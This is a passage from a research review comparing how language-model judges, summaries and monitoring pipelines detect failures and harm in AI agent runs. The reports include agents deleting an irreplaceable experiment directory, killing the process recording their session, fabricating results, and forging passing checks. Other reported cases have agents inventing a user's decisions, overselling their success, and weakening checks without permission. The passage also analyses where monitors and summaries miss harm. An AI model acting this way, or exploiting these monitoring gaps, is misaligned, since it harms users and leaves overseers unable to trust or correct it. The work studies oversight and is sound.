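At temperature 0, a setting meant to make a model's answers repeatable, asking the judge again still produced between 28% and 41% of the recovery that exact restoration achieved. Without this control, the whole recovery would have been attributed to restoration. The remaining 43 to 58 percentage points are good evidence that the missing steps mattered. A further control could have added irrelevant text of the same length, to check whether any longer record changes verdicts.

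Partial restoration also shows how much is lost when a log keeps only tool names. The database agent's judge could see from such a log that a backup command ran before the migration, but not that the backup file was empty.

Another test with the same models and benchmarks varied how much of the chosen stretch was hidden. Raising the hidden share from about 25% to 75% increased the failure rate in all four combinations of model and benchmark, for example from 24.3% to 31.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash on AgentProcessBench. The increases were small, between 3.4 and 8.1 percentage points, and the rate at 50% wasn't always between the other two. Most of the failures therefore occurred even when only a quarter of the evidence was hidden. Some of those must be due to inconsistency, but losing one important detail can also cause a failure.

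### Faults whose location is known

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, created the faults himself, which avoided the uncertainty about where the harm lies. A script handled refund requests correctly at a simulated customer-support desk, and a program then changed one step at a time. In one type of fault, the agent issues a refund without checking that the customer is eligible. The customer still gets the same reply, much as the database owner gets the same "verified" message after an empty backup.

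The test set had 300 faulty runs and 100 clean ones. The program made each faulty run from a correct run, called its clean parent. Four of the six fault types left the final reply unchanged, so a judge that saw only the request and reply read identical text for the faulty run and its parent. A 14-billion-parameter judge under this condition flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type, and flagged their clean parents at the same rate. Subtracting the parents' flag rate gives a detection score of zero for all four types. When the same model saw every step and was instructed to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs.

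That comparison changes the instructions as well as the view, so Mohammadi also varied the two separately. When the judge saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, its detection score was 0.69, compared with 1.00 when it was told to check each step. Under the reply-only instructions, it still flagged every refund that skipped the eligibility check or paid the wrong amount, but only 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent looked up the order a second time instead of reading the refund policy. So the full record was necessary, but for some faults the judge also needed to be told to use it.

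Seeing every step didn't help the judge much in catching false claims in the agent's reply. In one run, the agent told a customer it had cancelled a subscription, although nothing in the record mentioned one, and the judge that checked every step approved the run. Of four invented sentences, this judge flagged one all 8 times and the other three only once in 42 runs. A vote among three samples of the judge didn't solve the problem, because in 32 of the vote's 42 misses on these faults, none of the three had flagged the run.

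Mohammadi's results also show that verdicts can be unstable even when the judge sees the same evidence. Rerunning the reply-only judge on newer model-serving software, with a different output format, changed 111 of 400 verdicts. The old format gave the same decisions on the newer software, so the format change wasn't responsible. The flag rates on the four invisible fault types fell to between 20% and 26%, and the detection score remained zero.

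The perfect score on invisible faults comes from one artificial environment with one fault per run. When a language model handled 60 cases itself, a rule checker flagged 13, all because the agent had stopped too early. The judge that saw every step flagged 6 of those 13 and 4 of the other 47, while the judge that saw only the replies flagged 11 of the 13 and 18 of the 47. There are too few cases to rank the two judges, but both were far from perfect detection.

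### Written summaries against longer records

In Sheshanarayana and Goli's experiment, the judge can tell from the markers only that something is missing. A written summary could be more useful if it included the fact that the backup file is empty. But it could also mislead the judge by describing the backup as successful, which might make the judge less likely to abstain. The experiment's compaction rate of 20.3% therefore isn't an estimate of what written summaries lose.

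*Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of condensing an agent's attempts for a judge. The agent attempted each computer task ten times, and the judge chose the attempt it rated best. The chosen attempts succeeded on 55.0% of tasks when the judge saw a short summary of each attempt, 56.0% when it saw only screenshots, and 60.2% when it saw a step-by-step narrative of what each action had changed. A single attempt by the same agent succeeded 49.8% of the time on average.

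The narrative's advantage over the short summary amounts to about 19 of the benchmark's 361 tasks. The model that wrote the narratives received screenshots from before and after every action, with a close-up of where the agent had clicked, so it could record that a click on "Save" had done nothing even if the agent proceeded as if it had worked. A summary of the whole attempt can more easily omit such a detail.

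None of the three versions was the full record, though. The screenshot judge saw only five screenshots per attempt, because ten complete attempts wouldn't fit in its input. The success rate also depends on the computer's state at the end of an attempt, so it doesn't penalise harm along the way.

*Parsing the Stream* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) found a much larger advantage for a short version. A program read 12 real agent sessions and kept a compact page for each, listing the goal, the files the agent had touched, counts and recent activity. Two language models then answered 70 questions about the sessions. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 87% from the compact pages and 48% from the raw records, and the pages needed 57,000 input tokens instead of 779,000.

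Readers of the raw records saw only the last 100,000 characters, about 1% of an average session. That was enough to identify the user's latest request 83% of the time, but readers scored only 13% to 20% when asked to list every file the agent touched. Readers of the compact pages scored almost 100% on that task. Pakhomov and Nijkamp acknowledge that the questions covered fields that the pages display by name. Their result shows that a short version with the right fields is far better than the end of a long log.

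None of these three experiments compares one judge's assessments of harm based on a complete run with its assessments based on a written summary of that run. That comparison would answer the question much more directly.

### Reading in one pass or in pieces

Splitting the record is another way to deal with length. A judge can read it one piece at a time or start with large sections and narrow the search. This is worth trying because *TRAJDEBUG* reports that seven models' average accuracy in finding the critical error falls as runs get longer.

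In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared reading methods on 220 failed runs from three agent systems. The judge received the correct answer to the agent's task and had to name the step at which failure became inevitable. The figures are averages over the three systems.

| Reading method | Correct step |
|---|---|
| Whole record at once | 28.1% |
| Repeatedly choosing the half that contains the error | 12.9% |
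| One step after another | 16.7% |
| Looking up parts of the record as needed | 30.3% |

All four scores are low, but halving the record did particularly badly. One plausible reason is that each choice discards half the run based on a coarse judgment, and the judge can't return to what it discarded. Finding one step among 32 takes five such choices. Even if each were right 80% of the time, independently of the others, only $0.8^5$, or 33%, of searches would end at the right step.

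Chen and colleagues suggest that reading step by step did worse because the text accumulates until the prompts are too long for the model to use well. In an earlier benchmark with shorter runs, this method was the best at identifying the step. Looking up parts as needed beat reading everything at once by only about two percentage points, too little to show which is better. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), whose judge tracks tens of subgoals over hundreds of steps, also settled on a single request for the whole run after exploring other designs.

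Changing what the record contained affected accuracy more than adding one way of searching it. When Chen and colleagues removed each agent's inputs and the description of the system, leaving only the agents' outputs, the accuracy of a judge given the whole record at once fell from 28% to 16%. Without the inputs, a judge can't tell whether an agent ignored a warning or never received it. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) reports that a single judge located 49% of 281 errors when given a description of the agent's architecture, up from 31% without it. Dividing the work among several specialised judges still gave better results.

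## Failures found by annotating full runs

In the controlled experiments, a program chose which steps to hide, or a researcher planted the faults. To learn which failures agents produce on their own, someone has to read complete runs and mark what went wrong. Rahman and colleagues did this for 2,518 runs and released part of the collection as the TRAVERSE benchmark.

### Marking the first mistake

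The runs comprise 1,851 from work in a computer terminal (labelled "computer use" in the study), 565 from software repair and 102 from biological data analysis. Two annotators independently looked for the first mistake in each run. A step counts as a mistake if the agent made a decision that changes something (just reading a file does not count), the decision was wrong on the evidence available at that moment, and it led away from any path that could still solve the task.

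Under the second condition, the database agent's decision to continue would probably not count as a mistake. Going on to the migration is reasonable if the backup command gives no error message, so annotators could mark every step of a run as correct even though the backup was empty. The third condition is stricter than the actual labels, since agents went on to solve the task in 343 runs with a marked mistake.

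The annotators' agreement was κ = 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where it was. Cohen's κ measures agreement beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two people agree and $p_e$ the share on which they would agree by luck. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than luck. These values are good for such a difficult task. However, the annotation tool showed suggestions from a language model, at least for the biology runs. Annotators had instructions to check each step themselves, but two people who see the same suggestion may agree more often than they otherwise would.

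### What agents did next

The agent still solved the task in 30.5% of the 1,122 runs with a first mistake. In 38.5% of these 1,122 runs, the agent's later reasoning never acknowledged the mistake, according to a language model that read the runs, and in 72.6% the agent carried on without correcting it. Rahman and colleagues call the combination of not recovering, not noticing and carrying on a "failure signature", but all three occurred together in only 13.7% of these runs. If the three were independent, they would occur together in about 19% of runs ($0.695 \times 0.385 \times 0.726$), so the name suggests a stronger pattern than the data show.

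Differences between the two main kinds of task explain much of this. Software agents overlooked 76% of their first mistakes and still solved the task 72% of the time, because a failing test often exposed what they had missed. Computer-use agents usually noticed their first mistake but solved the task only 19% of the time.

Pooling these runs would be misleading. Across all of them, agents that noticed their mistake recovered less often than agents that didn't, but only because most of the agents that noticed were doing computer-use tasks, where recovery is rare. Within each kind of task, noticing made almost no difference. In software tasks, 76% of agents recovered whether or not they noticed. In computer-use tasks, 18% of agents that noticed recovered, compared with 16% of those that didn't.

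Annotators judged the last step correct in about 84% of failed software and computer-use runs, so checking only the last step would usually miss the mistake. The early steps are more useful to check, at least for computer use, where the median first mistake was at step 7 and the median failed run had 24 steps. But 588 failed runs (43% of all failures) had no single decisive mistake, and the figures on noticing and recovering from mistakes exclude them.

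### Judges that look for the mistake

For the TRAVERSE benchmark, Rahman and colleagues selected 1,423 runs and asked six language models to identify the first mistake in each or say there was none. The best model for each type of run found the exact step in 26.8% of failed software runs, 32.3% for computer use, and 63.2% for biology, where runs were much shorter. GPT-5.5 came within three steps of the mistake in 48.7% of software runs, which could save a human reviewer a lot of reading.

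The table gives results for three of the judges. The share of clean runs each judge flagged is calculated from its published precision (the share of flagged runs that had failed) and recall (the share of failed runs that it flagged).

| Task and judge | Exact step found | Failed runs flagged | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 71% | 48% |
| Software, GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 82% | 55% |
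| Software, Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 32% | 17% |
| Computer use, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.9% | 97% | 70% |
| Computer use, GPT-5.5 | 32.3% | 98% | 80% |
| Computer use, Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.6% | 92% | 51% |

Rahman and colleagues conclude that detecting a failure is far easier than locating it. They cite detection F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of up to 88% on computer-use runs. But three quarters of those runs had failed, so a judge that flagged every run would score 86%. On software runs, flagging every run would score 68%, higher than five of the six judges. The judges therefore seem barely better at detecting failures than at locating them.

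If only one of 1,000 software runs contained a failure, a judge with GPT-5.5's rates would raise about 550 flags, at most one of them correct. The prompt asked for the earliest error, which may encourage a judge to find one. Newer models may also do better.

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark, contains 148 runs of search and software agents in which experts marked 841 errors. A judge model had to name both the type and the location of each error. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 11%, with 18% on search runs and 5% on software runs. Three of the eight models couldn't process the software runs because the logs were too long. The difference between 11% and the TRAVERSE results doesn't measure progress, because finding and naming every error is a harder task than finding the first mistake.

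### A small model trained on the labels

Rahman and colleagues also trained Scout, a judge with 4 billion parameters, which is much smaller than the other judges. They gave another language model the correct labels for each training run and had it explain every step, then kept only the explanations whose verdicts matched the labels. They first trained Scout to imitate these explanations on 1,904 software and computer-use runs, then improved it with reinforcement learning.

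The reward for that second stage had to deal with a problem that rare failures create everywhere. Most steps are correct, so a judge can do well on average by approving everything. Let $R_c$ be the share of correct steps that Scout labels correct and $R_i$ the share of wrong steps that it labels wrong. Approving every step gives $R_c = 1$ and $R_i = 0$, which averages to a comfortable 0.5 but multiplies to zero. For failed runs, the researchers therefore used

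$$r = 0.7\,R_c R_i + 0.3\,v,$$

where $v$ is 1 if Scout's verdict on the whole run is right and 0 otherwise. The second term gives Scout something to learn from before it has caught its first wrong step. For clean runs, Scout earns the 0.7 only if it approves every step.

Rahman and colleagues report that Scout locates first mistakes better than the large judges on runs held out from training. They also used it to choose among several attempts at the same task. On 89 terminal tasks, the chosen attempts succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 84.3% when Gemini 3.1 Pro chose and 81.8% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6. On 500 software tasks, Scout's choices succeeded 78.0% of the time, solving only three more tasks than Gemini 3 Flash's. On biology tasks, which Scout had never seen in training, it raised success from 50.1% to 53.2%. Training on annotated failures helps, though the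 large gain comes from the smallest coding benchmark. The selection test also measures only task success, so it doesn't show whether Scout would avoid choosing an attempt that did harm.

### Harm and fabrication in solved runs

A separate safety audit covered all runs, including the solved ones. The main judge flagged 65 unsafe actions, among them 19 overwritten files, 17 data deletions and 13 destroyed databases. None of these actions was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and the agent acknowledged no risk in 97% of cases.

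Between 3 and 14 solved runs included an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which of two judges made the decision. The collection contains about 1,150 solved runs, so the rate is somewhere between 0.3% and 1.2%. Rahman and colleagues say that the two judges disagreed most on this question. The true number could also be higher. Their description of the method says that a keyword search proposed the candidates, and a keyword search finds only the commands that its author thought of. (They also report that a simple pattern search would miss 77% of the 65 actions, which is hard to reconcile with that description unless the judge found more on its own.)

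In one of these runs, an agent was building a software project when the disk filled up. To make room, it deleted the largest directory it could find, and the build then succeeded. The directory held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks of computation. "Freed disk space" would be an accurate label for that step, but it leaves out what the directory contained and whether another copy existed. Testing the finished build would not reveal either fact.

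Annotators can miss this sort of harm even when they label every step. They had marked 54% of the unsafe actions as correct, probably because the definition of a mistake covers only an action's effect on the task, and deleting somebody's experiment doesn't lead away from building the project. Scout learned from labels made under the same definition, so a high Scout score is weak evidence that a run was harmless. In another solved run, the agent killed the process recording its session, so a reviewer could not rely on the full record to show what followed.

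Some agents fabricated success. In one solved run, the agent made up a result instead of computing it. Other agents wrote placeholder solutions, simulated a finished run or forged a passing check, mostly in open-ended scientific tasks without an automatic check. A summary needs to include how the agent obtained its result, because a line such as "analysis complete" followed by a number could describe either a computed result or an invented one.

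### Broken rules behind a normal final state

Fourteen harmful runs are too few to estimate how much harm a final check misses. Customer-service tests give larger numbers. In *AgenTest*, Quan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that handle bookings, orders and phone contracts, using two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash. They extracted business rules from the agents' instructions and tool descriptions, and had a language model add rules that any such business would expect. Each rule became a test with a situation, a request and a required or forbidden response. For example, if the user asks to change someone else's booking, the agent must refuse. A simulated customer then talked to the agent.

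In one case, Alice asks the airline agent to add a checked bag to Bob's reservation. The agent adds the bag, charges Bob's credit card and reports success. The final database state is valid, since Bob could have asked for the bag himself, and a record of the final booking doesn't show who made the request.

Two of the researchers reviewed every AgenTest run. Of the runs with a confirmed violation, 60% with DeepSeek and 59% with Qwen could not be detected from the final state alone. Some of these left the database unchanged (42% of all runs with a violation for DeepSeek and 37% for Qwen). The others changed it to a state that an agent following the rules could also have produced, as with Bob's bag. An evaluator who only looks for unexpected changes would miss both groups.

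### Wrong order and wrong arguments

Some violations concern only the order of events. Agents acted before a required check or before the customer had confirmed, and Quan and colleagues count 12 rules broken in this way with DeepSeek and 25 with Qwen. If the customer would have agreed anyway, the final booking is the same. In a more serious case, mentioned earlier, an agent deleted a backup before the data transfer had finished. This case comes from HORIZON, a benchmark for which Wang and colleagues collected more than 3,100 runs on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. A checklist with the entries "data transferred" and "old backup removed" would look the same whichever happened first. The evaluator needs to know when each operation finished as well as when it started, because the transfer had already started when the agent deleted the backup.

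Wrong arguments were the most common problem in AgenTest, accounting for 43 of the 89 rules broken with DeepSeek and 46 of the 121 broken with Qwen. The agent chooses a suitable tool but gives it an invalid value, or one that neither the customer nor a tool supplied. A log that keeps only tool names would not show these errors.

Deshpande and colleagues document a small example in a coding run. The agent wrote code to show the first 20 entries of a repository's file list, but the variable held one long string, so the program printed its first 20 characters, one per line. The summary "Listed repository files" would describe the agent's intention correctly but misreport the result, because it leaves out the variable's type and the actual output.

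Sometimes even the complete call and its reply are not enough. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026), an audit of the simulated environments in which researchers test agents, found a car-rental tool that ignores the end time of the booking but repeats it in the success message. A tool in a medical benchmark replies that a request was executed successfully without writing anything. In both cases, only an inspection of the stored data reveals the problem. (No task in the first benchmark uses the car-rental tool, so its fault could not have affected any results there.)

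### Early errors and delegated work

A mistake can also make later steps wrong even though each of them looks sensible. In a database case from HORIZON, an agent builds an intermediate table without filtering out deleted records. Every later analysis uses that table, so all the totals are too high. A list of phases shows that the table came first but not which later results depend on it, so a reviewer who checks only the last calculation will find nothing wrong.

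Counting errors by type is misleading for the same reason. In Rahman and colleagues' runs, faulty actions such as invalid commands make up 45% of all mistakes but only 24% of first mistakes. Reasoning and planning errors make up 35% of all mistakes and 46% of first mistakes. A developer who used only the totals might work on command syntax without addressing the false assumptions behind many of the bad commands.

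*From Anomalies to Failures* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) represents each failed run as a graph, with arrows showing which errors caused or worsened others and which led to the final failure. Harmless oddities, such as a repeated tool call, are left out of the causal part of the graph. The researchers kept 100 of 150 failed runs, those whose graphs two AI agents both accepted. The graphs scored 71.5 on a measure of similarity to graphs made by human experts. Dropping a third of the runs probably favoured failures with a clear cause. The set also contains only failed runs, so it excludes any harm that occurred in runs with a successful result.

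An agent can say it is delegating a task and then fail to do so. In a run from Deshpande and colleagues, a managing agent wrote that it would now call its search agent with a detailed task, but the code it produced only printed the text of the task, so no search took place. A summary based on what the agent said it was doing would list a delegated search. To find this error, a reviewer needs a saved log of the call or of the search agent's own work that shows whether the search agent ever started. An error inside a search that did take place would be at least as hard to see from a one-line result.

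### Finer labels and less agreement

More specific labels seem likely to help, since "destructive action" is more informative than "faulty action". Rahman and colleagues listed 88 types of mistake in 10 families before they started. Two language models then classified each of the 6,967 mistakes that the annotators had marked, and found 78 of the 88 types.

| What the two models had to decide | Agreement (κ) |
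|---|---|
| In which third of the run the mistake fell | 0.81 |
| Which of 10 families it belonged to | 0.66 |
| Whether it was new or the result of an earlier mistake | 0.64 |
| Which of 88 types it was | 0.30 |

If both models used the families in the published proportions, they would agree by chance on about 28% of mistakes, so κ = 0.66 means they agreed on about 76%. Chance agreement on the exact type is much lower. Assuming it is 5%, κ = 0.30 means the models agreed on only about a third of the mistakes. The researchers therefore base their conclusions on families rather than single types.

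Grouping failures into families is sensible for describing common mistakes, but it can obscure rare ones, just as coarse summaries do. "Destructive action" is one of 14 types in the action family, which also includes commands with a spelling error. The family label is fairly reliable, but it doesn't distinguish a deletion from a misspelled command. The exact label would, but a second judge might well have chosen a different one. Inconsistent labels also inflate estimates of unseen behaviour, because one kind of failure recorded under two names can look like two kinds that occurred once each.

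Human annotators also disagree when there are few categories. Two experts who sorted 40 HORIZON failures into seven categories reached κ = 0.61. A language model reached κ = 0.84 with one human annotator, which Wang and colleagues treat as support for using it on all the runs. But that agreement may partly reflect the one annotator's habits, and 40 runs provide little evidence about categories that rarely occur.

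Asking about one rule at a time may work better than choosing among 88 types. AgenTest combines fixed checks of tool calls and data with a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, for questions about the conversation. In 1,512 runs with DeepSeek, it reported 195 violations, of which human reviewers confirmed 161. Quan and colleagues report 97.6% overall agreement, which implies only about two missed violations. The false-alarm rate works out at about 2.5%, against 55% for GPT-5.5 on the TRAVERSE software runs. That difference is large, but it can't be attributed to narrow questions alone because the tasks and judges also differ.

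Someone has to think of a rule before they can ask a narrow question about it. Of the 89 broken rules with DeepSeek, 45 appeared in neither the agent's instructions nor its tool descriptions. A language model can suggest such rules, but about a fifth of the rules it inferred from general knowledge were wrong.

Human reading remains the fallback, but it is slow. Annotators needed 30 to 40 minutes for each TRAIL run and were paid $12.66 per run. At that rate, reading the 3,000 or so runs needed to catch a one-in-1,000 failure would take about 1,750 hours and cost about $38,000. Two independent readings would double the time and the cost.

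### From benchmark samples to real use

None of these collections can show how often the failures happen in deployment. The probability that a run does a particular kind of harm is

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{situation}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{situation}),$$

if the harm can occur only in that situation. People who build a benchmark choose the situations, so at best they measure the second factor. In TRAVERSE, 62% of the benchmark runs failed because the researchers selected the runs to include many failures of each kind of task. The full collection is no closer to a random sample of real work, since it consists of benchmark tasks that several models attempted.

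AgenTest shows that the violation rate depends strongly on the situations tested. When the simulated customer behaved normally, 6 of 504 runs with DeepSeek (1.2%) contained a violation. In the next two rounds, the customer used tactics designed to provoke errors, such as giving consent before hearing the details, and the rate rose to about 11% with the same agent and rules. To estimate its own rate, a company has to know how often its customers behave this way.

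Such tests can also underestimate the risk. Quan and colleagues tested one rule at a time, and three other testing methods found 20 violations with DeepSeek that AgenTest had missed, most of them in longer tasks with several goals. A sandbox can hide recklessness too. An agent that deletes the largest directory does no harm if the test environment contains only disposable files, but the same habit could do serious damage on a researcher's computer.

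An annotated case shows that a particular agent can fail in a particular situation. Estimating how often that failure happens requires records of real use, such as monitored coding sessions, that keep the details needed to detect it.

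## Summaries in use at laboratories and evaluation institutes

AI companies and evaluation institutes monitor more agent activity than their staff could read. Language models condense or search the records, and people check a small part of the output. Published accounts describe the checks on flagged cases in some detail but include far fewer measurements of what the models missed.

### Summaries of summaries at Anthropic

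In October 2024, Anthropic gave its model Claude the ability to operate a computer. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website might be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks, and a single click looks the same in both cases. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic looks for harms that become visible only across many interactions.

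The method has two stages. First, a language model reads one interaction (a prompt and Claude's response), which can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, and writes a summary of a few hundred tokens covering the user's intent and any real-world outcome. Then a model reads hundreds of these summaries, usually all from one user, and writes a report on that user's activity. The report sorts the activity by type, assesses possible harms and cites representative interactions so that a reviewer can open the originals. The model also assigns a harm level, which Anthropic uses to decide what people should review.

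Suppose a user has 300 interactions of 100,000 tokens each. With 300-token summaries, the second stage reads 90,000 tokens instead of 30 million. The label "clicked a button" could describe either a tester or a click farm, but 300 summaries of clicks on adverts from one account don't look much like testing. Grouping interactions by user can therefore reveal harm that isn't evident in any single interaction, as long as each summary keeps enough detail, such as which button the user wanted clicked.

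The model's instructions describe known harms and require it to flag anything else overtly harmful. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the instructions did not explicitly cover.

However, the system is used to detect people who misuse Claude, not mistakes by the agent. The summary "Backed up and migrated a database" would be adequate for that purpose even if the backup was empty.

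### What Anthropic's ratings measured

Members of Anthropic's Safeguards team compared interaction summaries with the original text and images. Some interactions came from real users and others from red-teaming, in which staff deliberately try to misuse the system. The raters judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough to decide whether an interaction was harmful, and 98% complete enough. These percentages cover the top two grades on a four-point scale, so they include summaries with minor defects.

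The completeness rating is valuable because the raters read the original and could notice what the summary left out, but it is an average over all interactions. If 1% of the sample was harmful and every summary of a harmful interaction omitted the harm, the completeness score could still be 98%. A separate score for harmful interactions would show whether summaries omit harm, and the red-teaming examples should make it possible to calculate one. Sumers and colleagues publish neither that score nor the number of summaries rated.

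The researchers call the quality of the second-stage reports "harder to measure" because these reports contain more abstract inferences. Reviewers first read the report on a user. If they agreed that it indicated a possible violation, they read the cited prompts and a random sample of the user's prompts. If the report looked harmless, they did not read the original prompts.

The team then calculated precision and recall for the harm levels, using the reviewers' judgments as the correct answers, but published neither figure. Even a high recall could be misleading, because if reviewers cleared users based on the report alone, a user whose violation the report left out would count as correctly cleared.

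Sumers and colleagues say that having people review traffic that no classifier has flagged raises privacy concerns and is impractical because of the volume. They also describe their method as early research. Apart from known red-teamers, the most harmful behaviour they found was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. That is reassuring, but the finding comes from the monitor itself, so it doesn't rule out worse behaviour that the monitor missed.

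Later accounts are less detailed. *Building safeguards for Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how the company's Safeguards team identifies misuse and builds defences. C# Corner's summary of that post, *Safeguarding Claude*, lists hierarchical summarisation as a way to detect large-scale harms such as influence operations.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the company's report, describes a pipeline for monitoring agents. The pipeline may or may not use hierarchical summaries, and it does not cover all use of agents. A first monitor flags activity, a second stage filters out false positives, and researchers read about 50 of the remaining runs a week, or roughly 2,600 a year. Reading those runs shows how many of the final flags are correct. The researchers would also have to read some of the discarded flags to learn how many real cases the filter removes,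 and some unflagged runs to learn what the first monitor misses.

### One timeline for a 13-million-token run

Transect, which Pilditch and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute released in October 2026, represents one very long run as a numbered sequence of the main agent's outputs, with several layers of information aligned to it. Programs fill some layers by copying recorded facts, such as token use, messages from a human operator and the launch of each sub-agent. Language models fill the others by assigning labels. A reviewer can go directly from any label or event to the output it came from, a link that many macro-actions lose.

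Pilditch and colleagues built Transect on Inspect Scout, a tool that UK AISI developed with Meridian Labs for reviewing transcripts. CAISI, UK AISI's American counterpart, also uses language models to help review transcripts. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* mentions examples of cheating that CAISI found this way in its own tests.

The demonstration run came from an experiment in which an agent receives the research question behind an unpublished machine-learning paper and must write its own paper. The operator could help with technical problems but did not direct the research. Over the run, the main agent made 554 tool calls and launched sub-agents 79 times.

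The timeline shows that the agent first spent a long stretch sorting out permissions and tools. It then alternated between building a benchmark, evaluating models and trying to falsify the results, and finished mostly with writing and self-review. Writing and self-review took about three quarters of the tokens spent on new work, while thinking up solutions took about 22,000 tokens, far less than 1%. Only 2 of the main agent's 580 outputs were labelled "Hypothesising", compared with 56 labelled "Reflecting".

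Pilditch and colleagues suggest that the agent may have received two "Hypothesising" labels because it formed few hypotheses, or because it formed them in passing and the scanner gave each output only one principal label. They conclude that a missing label is weak evidence that the behaviour was absent. It is even weaker evidence that the agent never ran a single bad command, especially as none of the ten research activities in this analysis concerns harm. Users who think to check for a harm such as deleted data can add a scanner for it.

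Delegated work is harder to follow. Sub-agents generated 89% of the tokens, and Transect labels each sub-agent by what the main agent asked it to do, which may differ from what it did. An extra scanner traced shared files and found 922 cases in which one session read a file that another had written. The purpose of the access remained unclear in 558 of these cases (61%). Pilditch and colleagues also note that an agent may open a file without using its contents.

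A more direct check, which didn't need activity labels, used a program to search three publication registries for the references in the agent's paper. The program couldn't confirm 18 of the 46 references, compared with 4 of 69 in the human-written paper on the same question. An unconfirmed reference isn't necessarily invented, but the check gives a reviewer 18 references to look up, whereas the label "Manuscript write-up" doesn't indicate that anything might be wrong.

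### Choosing labels before or after seeing the run

Claude Opus 4.7 labelled every output of the main agent five times, and the most frequent label became the final one. All five labels agreed for about 82% of outputs, both when the categories were general research activities and when they were written for this task. Transect displays disagreements beside the labels so that a reviewer can see which labels are uncertain.

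Such agreement doesn't show that the labels are right. Pilditch and colleagues say that measuring false positives and false negatives would require independent human labels, which they did not collect, so the demonstration cannot show how often Transect misses a failure.

They are also concerned about how much freedom language models give the analyst, who chooses the judge model, the wording of the rubric, the unit to label (single tool calls or longer chains of action) and the statistics to calculate. Ten such choices, each with two reasonable options, would allow $2^{10}$, or 1,024, different analyses of the same run. An analyst who tries several and reports the most interesting one may, without feeling dishonest, produce a finding that nobody can reproduce.

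Lining up events on one timeline can also suggest connections that aren't there. In the demonstration, a new phase began within three tool calls of 18 of the 57 operator messages. The run has 129 phases in 580 outputs, so if new phases began at random points, one would follow within three outputs of about half the messages, or around 30. The 18 therefore doesn't show that the messages changed what the agent was doing, and Pilditch and colleagues rightly present it only as a count of events that occurred close together.

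In Transect, evaluators fix the categories and definitions for a family of tests in advance and store every setting, so an analyst can't keep adjusting the labels until a run looks clean or alarming. Users can also test whether renaming a category changes the results. Anthropic's open-ended instruction is more useful for failures that nobody expected. I think evaluators could use both, with the fixed list for counting and an open question for finding new problems.

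*From Scores to Process Evidence* (2026), an ICML keynote, presents Automated Information Triage, a related method that starts from the claim an evaluation is meant to support. Experts first agree on the success criteria, milestones and rubrics. Scanners and language models then write a narrative of the run, identify its main decision points and provide evidence linked to the source. The output resembles Transect's, and the keynote also uses an AI research case. It leaves open whether these signals are valid, whether they transfer to other tasks, and where assistance to a reviewer becomes automated judgment.

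*Verifying the Verifiers* describes AutoTriage, a different system despite its similar name, and tests its validity against human labels. AutoTriage is a judge that investigates failed software tasks and decides what caused each failure. The best version could run code and tests itself, and its agreement with human labels was κ = 0.833, compared with 0.929 between human annotators. Weaker models too often blamed a faulty task when the agent was at fault, and the researchers could detect this bias only because they had human labels. But AutoTriage explains known failures, so its agreement score doesn't measure how well it would find hidden ones.

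### Coding sessions from real use

Transluce, an AI research organisation, looked for two kinds of misbehaviour in about 8,600 sessions in which people used coding agents for their own work (Zhang, 2026, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*). These were "overselling success", where an agent makes its work sound more complete or better tested than it is, and "monitor evasion", where it weakens checks on its work without the user's permission. A case counted as severe if the behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into production.

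| Sessions from | Severe monitor evasion | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat, a public dataset | 1.9% of 4,990 | 1.8% of 4,788 |
| Transluce's own work | 0.0% of 3,671 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

The headline rate of around 2% for each behaviour applies only to the public sessions. Pooling these with Transluce's own sessions lowers both rates to about 1.1%, which isn't representative of either group of users. The table includes no explanation of why the behaviours were so much rarer in Transluce's sessions. Zhang also warns against comparing models, because each handled a different, non-random set of sessions.

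In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Claude Opus 5 judged the transcripts using a detailed rubric for each behaviour. For overselling, the judge had to collect the agent's claims about its work and check each one against the tool outputs and the agent's reasoning. A claim that the tests passed counted as overselling if the agent never ran them and could easily have said so.

In one example, an agent was supposed to interview a user about a project, but the question tool was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent invented the user's decisions, saved them in a file for other agents to follow and presented a list of "Decisions Captured". The user asked where the answers had come from. An agent's closing message is a summary of the run, and a monitor that based its own summary on such messages would have recorded the invented decisions as real.

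The researchers wrote the rubrics with the help of another model, tried them on 100 random sessions and revised them after reading cases flagged as severe. They also compared the judge's results with their own hand labels for a small set of sessions. GPT-5.6 Sol then acted as a sceptical second judge. For each severe flag, it wrote the best argument that the behaviour had not occurred and decided whether to overturn the flag. The researchers read the cases where the two models disagreed.

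These steps mostly test whether the flags are correct. The second judge saw only severe flags, so it could remove false ones but not add missed ones. The hand-labelled set could reveal missed cases, but at a rate of 2%, even 100 random sessions would contain only about two severe ones, and there is a 13% chance they would contain none. The stated priority was avoiding false accusations, which is sensible for a public claim about how often agents misbehave, but it means the true rate could easily be higher. If the judge caught 60% of severe monitor evasion and made no false accusations, the true rate in the public sessions would be 3.2% instead of 1.9%.

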